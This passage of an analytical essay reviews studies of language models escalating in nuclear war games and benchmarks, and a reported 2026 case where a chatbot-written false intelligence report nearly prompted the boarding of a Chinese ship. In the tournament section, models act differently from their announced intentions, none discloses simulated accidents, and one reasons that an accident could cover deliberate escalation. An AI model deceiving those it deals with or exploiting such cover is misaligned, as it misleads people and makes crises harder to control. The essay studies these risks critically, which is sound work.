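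Later researchers changed different parts of this design. Elbaum and Panter kept the game but changed the model's instructions and the randomness of its output. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set two models against each other and let them bluff, build reputations and remember broken promises. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, dropped the game and asked models what real countries should do, repeating each question five times.

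### A tournament between three models

Payne, of King's College London, used GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had far more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army and a leader described as unpredictable. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had four steps:

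1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs, adapted from one the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight rungs were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten were nuclear. Each rung had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the rungs but not the scores. A side won immediately if it gained a large enough lead in territory.

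### What the 95% measures

Accounts of the study differ on whether 95% refers to nuclear use or to nuclear signalling by both sides, which includes alerts and threats. The paper reports that both sides signalled in 95% of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side reached the rung for tactical nuclear use or higher in the same share of games.

In the table, each model has 14 chances to reach a level, because the game it played against itself counts twice.

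| Level reached | Games in which at least one side reached it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 95% | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 76% | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| All-out nuclear war | Three occurrences in all | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14, both by accident |

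The figure for tactical use is probably a little too high. Payne counts every score of 450 or more, but two of the higher rungs, at 850 and 950, are threats. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne says that models three times made such threats when neither side had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike could be as low as 17, which is still 81%.

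The models launched nuclear strikes in most games, but only on a minority of turns. AI Frontiers repeats the popular claim that they "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which confuses the share of games with the share of decisions. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model chose a score of 450 or more and its opponent had a later turn to respond. Even if both players had also chosen such a score on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11%.

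All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the program escalated its chosen action to simulate an accident.

### Three ways of playing

Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched what it had announced. At higher levels it usually went further than it had announced, though it never destroyed cities despite often threatening to. Only half of Gemini's actions matched its announcements, so its opponents could not tell when to believe it. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models.

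No model chose a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest option they chose, returning to the starting positions, made up about 7% of all choices. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could track the response.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Nine open-ended games could run for 40 turns, while 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. In a typical open-ended game, GPT-5.2's highest score was 175, for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, compared with 900 in a typical deadline game. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory on the final turn. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat",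 ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's threats because GPT-5.2 had so often held back, and GPT-5.2 then attacked. A government could make the same mistake if it tested a model only in slow-moving exercises and concluded that the model was cautious.

The evidence for this change is fairly good for such a small tournament. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six chances without a deadline and eight of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and the results were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. But the games with deadlines also used more alarming scenarios, including an imminent nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He says that in earlier rounds GPT-5.2 held back even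 in the imminent-attack scenario because nobody enforced the deadline. That supports his explanation, but none of the nine open-ended games he reports used that scenario.

### Accidents that no model admitted

The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear rung, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of moving the model's action up by one to three rungs. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. The program told only that model that the change was an accident. At 10% a turn, a model that spent ten turns on nuclear rungs would have a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

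GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower rung of the escalation ladder in both of its all-out wars. In one, it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the program turned them into an attack on cities. In the other, it had chosen a final warning.

The instructions invited the three models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, which might have calmed the crisis, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Claude noted that an accident could give it cover for a further, deliberate step, because the other side might think both were part of a plan. This behavior is the study's most direct evidence on inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows without anyone intending it. Payne invented the accident rate, so the games are not evidence of how often real accidents would lead to war.

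### How much the rules explain

The rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' scores. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought an extra advantage. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical weapon. The models did not receive these scores, but they did receive the change in territory after each turn. Escalation also had a drawback because nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but deaths counted against a player only if they weakened its position.

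The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the model was told that it would lose allies if it backed down, and in another that survival required "decisive nuclear action". A model that followed these instructions had little reason to concede, so the complete absence of concessions is less surprising than Payne suggests.

He can fairly reply that models given the same instructions behaved very differently. In a scenario about keeping allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. The rules therefore can't fully explain the models' behavior. The differences between models are better evidence than the overall rate of nuclear use, which might fall sharply if the rules rewarded survival instead of territory, but many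 of these comparisons rest on one or two games.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, avoided some of these problems by asking models single questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed country has to decide how far to escalate a crisis or war. The other 75 cover arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, with 25 scenarios on each.

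The researchers filled in the names of different countries and sometimes added sentences that made the danger sound worse, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each one five times on each of eight models, for a total of 380,560 responses. They randomised the order of the options because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There was no correct answer. The main score was the share of answers in which the model recommended either nuclear option, and each scenario counted equally.

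| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
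| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats were common. Models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers asking the same question might therefore get different recommendations, only one of which was a nuclear threat. A more consistent model was not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

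Across all models, the share of nuclear answers varied by country, from 31% for North Korea and 20% for Pakistan to under 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries' strategies depend on threatening early nuclear use. Adding a sentence about an existential threat and another about a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

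A model that was cautious in one area was not necessarily cautious in another. Gemini recommended against escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended against cooperating on arms control in 69% of its answers. All the models advised countries not to build nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

### One model, two results

GPT-5.2 appears in both studies. In Payne's tournament it reached the level of tactical use or higher in nine of 14 chances, and in at least four of those nine its highest choice was an actual strike. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000.

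A game's many chances to escalate could account for some of the gap, but they can't explain the strikes. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had a 0.01% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so in only about one game in 600.

Repeated turns could explain the threats. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 15.1% of the time. If it did so with the same independent probability on each of 16 turns, the chance of at least one such choice would be about 93%. In Payne's tournament, it made nuclear signals or went further in 13 of 14 opportunities, also 93%. The match is partly luck, because the two studies define threats differently and a model's choices within a game are not independent. But GPT-5.2 seems to have shown a similar readiness to threaten in both studies, though not to strike.

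Several differences between the studies could account for the strikes. Payne's models faced an opponent that was attacking them, had a deadline in most of the games and lost territory if they held back. They also played the leader, while the models in the benchmark were told they were advisers. A model playing a fictional president may do what a president in a thriller would do, which may differ from what it would recommend to a real president. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same crisis twice and changing only its role, but neither study did so. Governments are more likely to use a model as an adviser, so the role in the benchmark is closer to real use, but multiple-choice questions are a poor imitation of an adviser's work. When the benchmark's researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time.

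### No human players

AI Frontiers quotes a *New York Post* headline that called AI models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts" and says the headline was accurate. Payne's study can't support that comparison because it had no human players. People have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record isn't directly comparable to the models' results because people have never played Payne's game, with its territory scores and frequent accidents.

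Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis. This is plausible, but people playing a war game don't expect to die either. A fair test would have people and models play the same scenarios under the same rules. In the closest study that Payne and Jensen's team cite, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. Some models were more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options. Jensen's team had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and wants future researchers to collect them.

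### Conditions in which models held back

Elbaum and Panter provide the clearest evidence that people can make models more restrained. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training, and ran each variation ten times. One variation changed the model's "temperature", which controls how often it picks less likely words. Each of the others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. The game scored each action, from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear attack.

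| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also cut violent actions by more than 80%. Nuclear actions by the eight countries fell from about six over ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They deliberately chose a model they expected to be hard to restrain, and argue that more advanced models should respond even better.

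Their results show that instructions change a model's advice, but not that the advice was good. The researchers tested one model in one starting situation and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that has to consider de-escalation every time might also recommend it when a country is under attack and needs to respond. Another 50-word instruction could make a model more aggressive instead of calmer, as the benchmark's added sentences did for three models. Lowering the temperature mainly makes answers more predictable, which helps only if the most likely answer is sensible.

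Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

Payne's tournament also included a first-strike scenario that resembles a false alarm. Each model was told, before either had acted, that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack. In one of these games, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to avoid, though it later threatened a nuclear response. Gemini, given the same warning in a game against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out attack on turn four. GPT-5.2 had issued three final warnings by then, so Gemini wasn't reacting to the intelligence alone. The games show that a model can question a warning, as Petrov did in 1983, but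 that another model may not.

In these games, GPT-5.2's restraint led its opponents to predict weak responses and escalate further. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the open-ended game, both sides held back and neither used a nuclear weapon. An AI adviser that recommends patience could therefore calm a crisis with a restrained opponent but encourage an aggressive one to escalate.

### Whether leaders would ever listen

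In June 2026 Peter W. Singer, a specialist in war and technology, objected in AI Frontiers that studies like Payne's distract from more likely dangers. He argues that their scenarios matter only if a leader gives the decision to a machine in advance or follows its advice during a crisis. He thinks neither will happen, because politicians trust their own judgement too much to let AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer thinks this was easy because neither would have considered giving it that authority.

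He also sees little military need for it. AI is useful for finding moving targets in huge amounts of data, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. He cites a review of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In his view, the real risks are an AI arms race, leaders who misjudge each other because of deception or overconfidence, and fast weapons that leave people less time to decide.

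Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues say they do not support it, but they defend their work on other grounds. Payne hopes that scholars can use models to help explore crises cheaply once they know where the models behave like people and where they don't. He also expects AI to take a growing part in assessing escalation and communicating during a crisis. Jensen and colleagues are concerned with the assessments and options that reach a leader, and want the officials who buy or oversee such systems to know how the systems behave.

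Singer is convincing about the headlines and about handing over the launch decision, but less convincing about advice. He says leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, but advice can shape that judgement while they are still forming it. Staff summaries written with AI, the indirect route that worries Shanahan, would work this way. Elbaum and Panter say American security agencies have already begun to use versions of commercial models. Singer's own concern about misperception applies here, since a model that overstates an enemy's hostility could mislead people even if they would never let it make decisions.

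None of the four studies tested this path, because no person received a model's advice and then made a decision. The Federation of American Scientists recommends joint tests of officers and AI, which could show how often officers catch a model's errors. When a model only advises, that rate matters more than how often it would choose to launch nuclear weapons itself.

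## A false AI-written intelligence report in 2026 and the limits of human checks

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that a chatbot had helped to write. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources. The chatbot was AI in today's sense, unlike the rule-based computers behind the Cold War alarms. People made every decision that followed from its answer, so the case is a rare example of officers acting on a language model's work outside a simulation.

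### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The case began when US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot drew on public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified material on the ship as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

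The report circulated across the military, and commanders began planning to intercept the ship. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site that retold CNN's story, officials examined the intelligence more closely only shortly before the operation. They found that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were in the air. Most retellings attribute the two best-known remarks, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", to one person. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*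 attributes each to a different person.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). As of early October, no American official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the story, and the Chinese government does not seem to have responded. Four sources are a fair number for a secret operation, but they may all have learned of it from the same internal account, and people who worry about the military's use of AI have a motive to tell reporters about its failures. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* sensibly adds the words "if true" before drawing lessons.

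CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and did not report where it was going. It also could not find out whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The retellings also differ on how the secret intelligence reached the chatbot. Most say the chatbot itself combined it with public information, which suggests a government system with access to classified databases. The Indian Express says the analyst supplied both kinds of material. If so, the analyst chose the evidence and the chatbot only interpreted it, so the analyst could have seen everything the answer was based on. In the other version, the chatbot may also have selected the evidence, and the analyst would have had more trouble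 noticing what it had misread or left out.

### A risk of war, and a much smaller risk of nuclear war

Some coverage overstated the episode's connection to nuclear weapons. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says the report almost started World War III. A headline in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says the ship carried "nuclear arms", although the report concerned components of a weapons programme. Biddle (2026) goes furthest, writing in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction.

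The danger in this incident was that a small operation at sea could escalate inadvertently. CNN's source spoke of a war, but no account mentions a nuclear alert, a warning of missile attack or a call to the president about nuclear options. Unlike the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which warned of an attack that would have arrived within minutes, the report concerned a ship's cargo, so nobody had to decide whether to launch missiles before an attack destroyed them.

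A nuclear war would have required several more steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boarding the ship had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an armed clash with China, that the clash had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a war, and that the war had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming nuclear. The chance of nuclear war would be 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 4,000. Governments should work hard to avoid a risk of that size, but an incident that carries it is far from a narrow escape. In this example, the chance of a conventional war with China would be twenty times as high, at 1 in 200.

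An earlier American mistake about a Chinese ship ended without fighting. In 1993 the United States accused a container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China protested angrily. People made that error without a chatbot, so the 2026 case does not show that AI makes mistakes human analysts would avoid. But the *Yinhe* was inspected in port with China's agreement, and armed troops boarding a ship during a regional war would have had less control over what happened next.

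### How the format hid the source

The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A cautious reader who saw the claim in a chatbot's answer would ask what it was based on. When the same claim appears in a standard intelligence report, readers assume that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Ynetnews describes the format as one that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says officials treated this report as regular intelligence.

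The format also left out the manifest entry. Had readers seen it beside the chatbot's interpretation, they could have asked whether the words really described a nuclear component and might have found the error. With only the conclusion, they could judge whether it was plausible and alarming but not whether it followed from the evidence. A secret shipment of nuclear components would have seemed quite plausible during a war with Iran that was partly about nuclear weapons.

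The report also drew on both intercepted signals and public shipping records, which may have made the finding look better supported than it was. These separate sources would be strong evidence if each independently showed a nuclear cargo. But if, for example, the signals showed only where the ship was going and the records showed only who owned it, neither would confirm what was on board, and the identification of the material would depend entirely on one chatbot's interpretation. CNN's account does not make clear which of these happened. In the second case, the report would have resembled the American screen in June 1980, where one failed chip produced what looked like two separate detections.

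Institutions obscured their sources before they had AI. KGB officers in London sent Moscow newspaper stories without naming the source, and NORAD's test messages had the format of an attack warning. A language model makes this kind of mistake easier because it can write in any official style within seconds. Writing up a badly supported claim used to take somebody an hour, during which the author might notice that the evidence was thin, but the analyst in 2026 could skip that work.

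### What kind of check caught the mistake

The analyst read the chatbot's answer, other officials read the report, commanders planned an operation to board the ship, and troops got ready to carry it out. By the usual definition, there was a human in the loop throughout. Yet nobody caught the error until shortly before the boarding, when somebody looked at the intelligence behind the report.

Extra readers catch more errors only if they look at the evidence separately. Suppose each of five readers has a 50% chance of noticing a false claim. If they check independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the last four assume that the first one checked, the claim gets past all five half the time. It is unclear which case is closer to what happened in 2026. TechRadar points out that nothing is publicly known about the verification procedures that applied before the report reached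 the people planning the operation. It is also not known whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced an error.

The late review may show that the safeguards worked, since armed forces normally re-examine their intelligence before using force, and here they did so in time. But officials may have looked again only by chance, with aircraft already flying, and nobody knows how many false reports with smaller consequences were never rechecked. The safeguards deserve credit only if the final review was a required step rather than one person's idea, which is unclear from CNN's account. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. This supports the more pessimistic view, but it is a single unnamed person's statement.

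The officials also had time, because a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea. Delaying a boarding by an hour to reread the manifest would do very little harm. Missile-warning officers have only minutes, but in 1979 they could check the display almost at once using direct lines from the sensors. Nobody can trace a paragraph in an intelligence summary back through an AI system and several databases that quickly. If an AI-written summary of an enemy's intentions had shaped the briefing before a missile alarm, the president would have to accept or ignore it without checking it.

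The number of errors that reach this last stage depends partly on how many people use the tools. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aimed to give AI to about three million military and civilian staff. TechRadar reports that within five months, more than 1.3 million of them had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts. Suppose they entered 20 million, and one in a million produced a false claim serious enough to move armed forces, for a total of 20 such claims. If later checks stopped 95% of them, one would still get through every five months. The real rates are unknown, but with this many users, even an error rate that looks tiny in testing could cause occasional crises.

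CNN's sources said there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before the military acts on it. Offices use different tools under different rules. One source said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and some officials said it increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

### Experiments on automation bias

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to automated advice that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid and some with instruments alone. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students followed the aid's wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

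Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, airline pilots in a simulator received a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments gave normal readings. Almost all of them shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that did not exist. An investigator who relied on the pilots' memories might have concluded that the pilots had checked the message against other evidence.

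In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied the question with a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgement, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers measure how often advice changed people's minds and whether people treated a machine's advice differently from a person's.

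People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

This pattern suggests that giving AI tools to millions of staff could be most dangerous early on, when many people with no experience gain a little. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust chatbots without enough scrutiny. This can fit the pattern even though younger analysts are presumably the most used to chatbots, because using a tool every day doesn't teach a person how it fails. An analyst who has asked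 a chatbot a thousand questions but rarely checked the answers may still know little about its mistakes.

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts or missile-warning officers. Most people in the 2024 study had no special training, and their mistakes had no consequences. Analysts have colleagues and supervisors to check their work, but they also have deadlines, and a manager who rewards speed could cancel out the benefit of training. An experiment on analysts would be more useful for judging the ship case than another study of the public. It could give them real but outdated intelligence, add a few false AI-generated claims, and vary whether they see the original evidence.

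Automation bias explains at most part of what happened in 2026. It may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, although the analyst may have checked it and still missed the error. It does not easily explain why commanders accepted the report, because they trusted a familiar kind of document and apparently did not know that AI had helped write it. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had told them that AI was involved.

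### Slovic and Lin's argument about accurate information

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin argue that making AI more accurate or checking it better would not be enough. They cite the CNN report as an example of false output, but they argue that even accurate information can lead to disaster if the people who receive it can't grasp what it means. In their view, an AI system could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm.

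Much of their argument concerns what Slovic calls psychic numbing. People rely on their feelings to recognise danger, and those feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A leader can understand that a strike would kill a million people and feel little more than if it killed a few thousand. Attention makes the problem worse, because leaders focus on outcomes that are easy to imagine, such as saving troops or ending a war, while famine, a changed climate and the collapse of hospitals abroad seem vague and distant.

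They support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a large city that would end it sooner with no more American deaths. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill two million. Afterwards the researchers showed participants both versions of the strike and let them decide again.

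| What participants saw | Support for the strike killing 100,000 | Support for the strike killing two million | Support for either strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike and the ground war | 31.6% | 27.6% | |
| Both strikes and the ground war | About 35%, by subtraction | 5.1% | 40% |

When participants saw one strike, raising the number of deaths from 100,000 to 2 million reduced support by only four percentage points, a very small drop for so many more deaths. If half the sample read each version, the gap would probably be more than chance, so people did not ignore the numbers completely.

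Seeing the two strikes together made people much more sensitive to the difference between them, and support for the larger one fell sharply. But more people chose some nuclear strike. Slovic and Lin argue that the worse option made killing 100,000 people look more acceptable. That effect is fairly modest on these figures, since support for the smaller strike was only about three points higher than when participants saw it alone. Some participants may also have changed their answer just because the researchers asked them to think again.

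The experiment is relevant to AI because decision support often consists of a list of options, and some specialists want AI to find options that tired staff have missed. Even if every option and casualty estimate were correct, a longer list could make a nuclear strike look like the moderate choice. Slovic and Lin have a similar worry about a Pentagon review that seeks to give the president more nuclear options. A list that also showed the best non-nuclear choices and described the victims might reduce this risk.

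Slovic and Lin have less evidence for their argument about AI. The experiment did not involve AI, and the participants were ordinary citizens who answered a survey once, without advisers. Presidents might be more careful, or pressure might make them think less clearly. AI could well overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, as Slovic and Lin fear, but it can also filter information, and they do not show which effect would be larger.

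One of their examples, a hypothetical military exercise, resembles Depp and Scharre's example of missiles being fuelled. An AI system correctly reports that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as a possible sign of preparations. In the case of the Chinese ship, the mistake came earlier, in the identification of the cargo. Requiring someone to verify AI output could catch the false cargo claim, but in the exercise it would only confirm that the launchers had moved.

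Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports a more dramatic fear among specialists, that people with the power to launch will depend so heavily on AI that they follow its instruction to fire. Slovic and Lin's version is more plausible because it assumes only that AI influences what a leader hears, which may already happen through staff summaries written with AI. In his 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin allowed that AI could make maintenance and planning more efficient, but he judged some of the risks to be inherent in machine learning. He and Slovic now call for institutional guardrails that would protect leaders from their own worst impulses, even when AI output pushes them to act.

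### What the human-control pledges cover

Governments have concentrated on a different danger, that a machine might launch nuclear weapons by itself. Peter W. Singer's article for AI Frontiers describes how concern about AI in nuclear decisions has reached the United Nations, meetings between American and Chinese leaders, and Congress. Several pledges and laws now address it.

| Measure | Who has accepted it | What it covers | Whether it would have applied to the report about the ship |
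|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Only if the report had fed into a nuclear decision |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorization act, December 2024 | United States | Human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | No |
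| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | A majority of member states | Human control of nuclear command systems that use AI | Probably not, since the analyst worked outside nuclear command |
| AI-incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Communication about AI incidents | Possibly, once officials knew that AI was involved |

The 2024 statement was the first in which the United States and China together affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is short and has no means of verification. Chatham House proposes extending the commitment to all nuclear-armed states, or having each leader make a separate statement if a joint one is too difficult. It also wants talks in which governments explain how they see AI's role in strategic stability. Such talks could cover more than a pledge, including warning and intelligence as well as launch.

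*A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, an opinion piece from the Asia Research Institute, argues for turning the Biden-Xi statement into a pact that includes Russia. Until January 2025, Russia had refused to discuss reducing nuclear risks, including those from AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made public commitments as explicit as those in the table. Some may keep people in control anyway, for the reasons Singer gives.

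The 2022 statement is the most broadly worded of the national pledges, since "informing" a nuclear decision could include missile warning and intelligence. But like General Cotton's promise to keep a person in the loop, it leaves open what that person has to do. In the ship case, people were involved at every stage, and one of them passed on a false claim.

The American law is narrower. It states as policy that the use of AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This guards against a machine that launches by itself, like the fully automatic design that Soviet generals rejected, but it does little to ensure that what the president believes when giving the order is true.

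The UN resolution covers AI throughout nuclear command systems, including early warning. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against this one. Even if every nuclear power obeyed it, an analyst at Special Operations Command could use a chatbot to interpret a cargo list, because such work is not part of nuclear command. Nuclear weapons would become relevant only later, if the operation led to a war.

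China's stated position sounds wider. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Jiang Bin, a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry, said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control and criticised "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". He was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, not to the incident with the ship. His criticism could apply to intelligence reports as well as weapons. But "excessively" has no agreed meaning, and a statement about American conduct is weak evidence of how the Chinese military uses AI.

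On 25 September 2026, a week after CNN's report, the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents, following a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Shen Yi, a specialist in cyberspace governance at Fudan University, had called for something similar after the news about the ship. He argued in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that the two countries could set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

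Such a channel might have helped in the spring if American officials had known early enough that AI was involved. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo or, after a mistaken boarding, explained the error quickly. But they learned about the chatbot only at the last moment, and until then they would have thought they had a smuggling case. China would also have had to believe the explanation, and a government that has just boarded a foreign ship has an obvious reason to blame a computer. It is not yet clear whether either side would treat a mistake in secret intelligence as an AI incident.

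### Errors that come before the launch decision

Suppose the officials had not looked again, and the boarding had led to fighting between American and Chinese forces. China might then have moved its mobile missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. American satellites would have detected the movement correctly, and trained officers would have reported it. If the president had then ordered a nuclear strike, a person would have made the decision and people would have carried it out, so both governments would have kept their 2024 promise.

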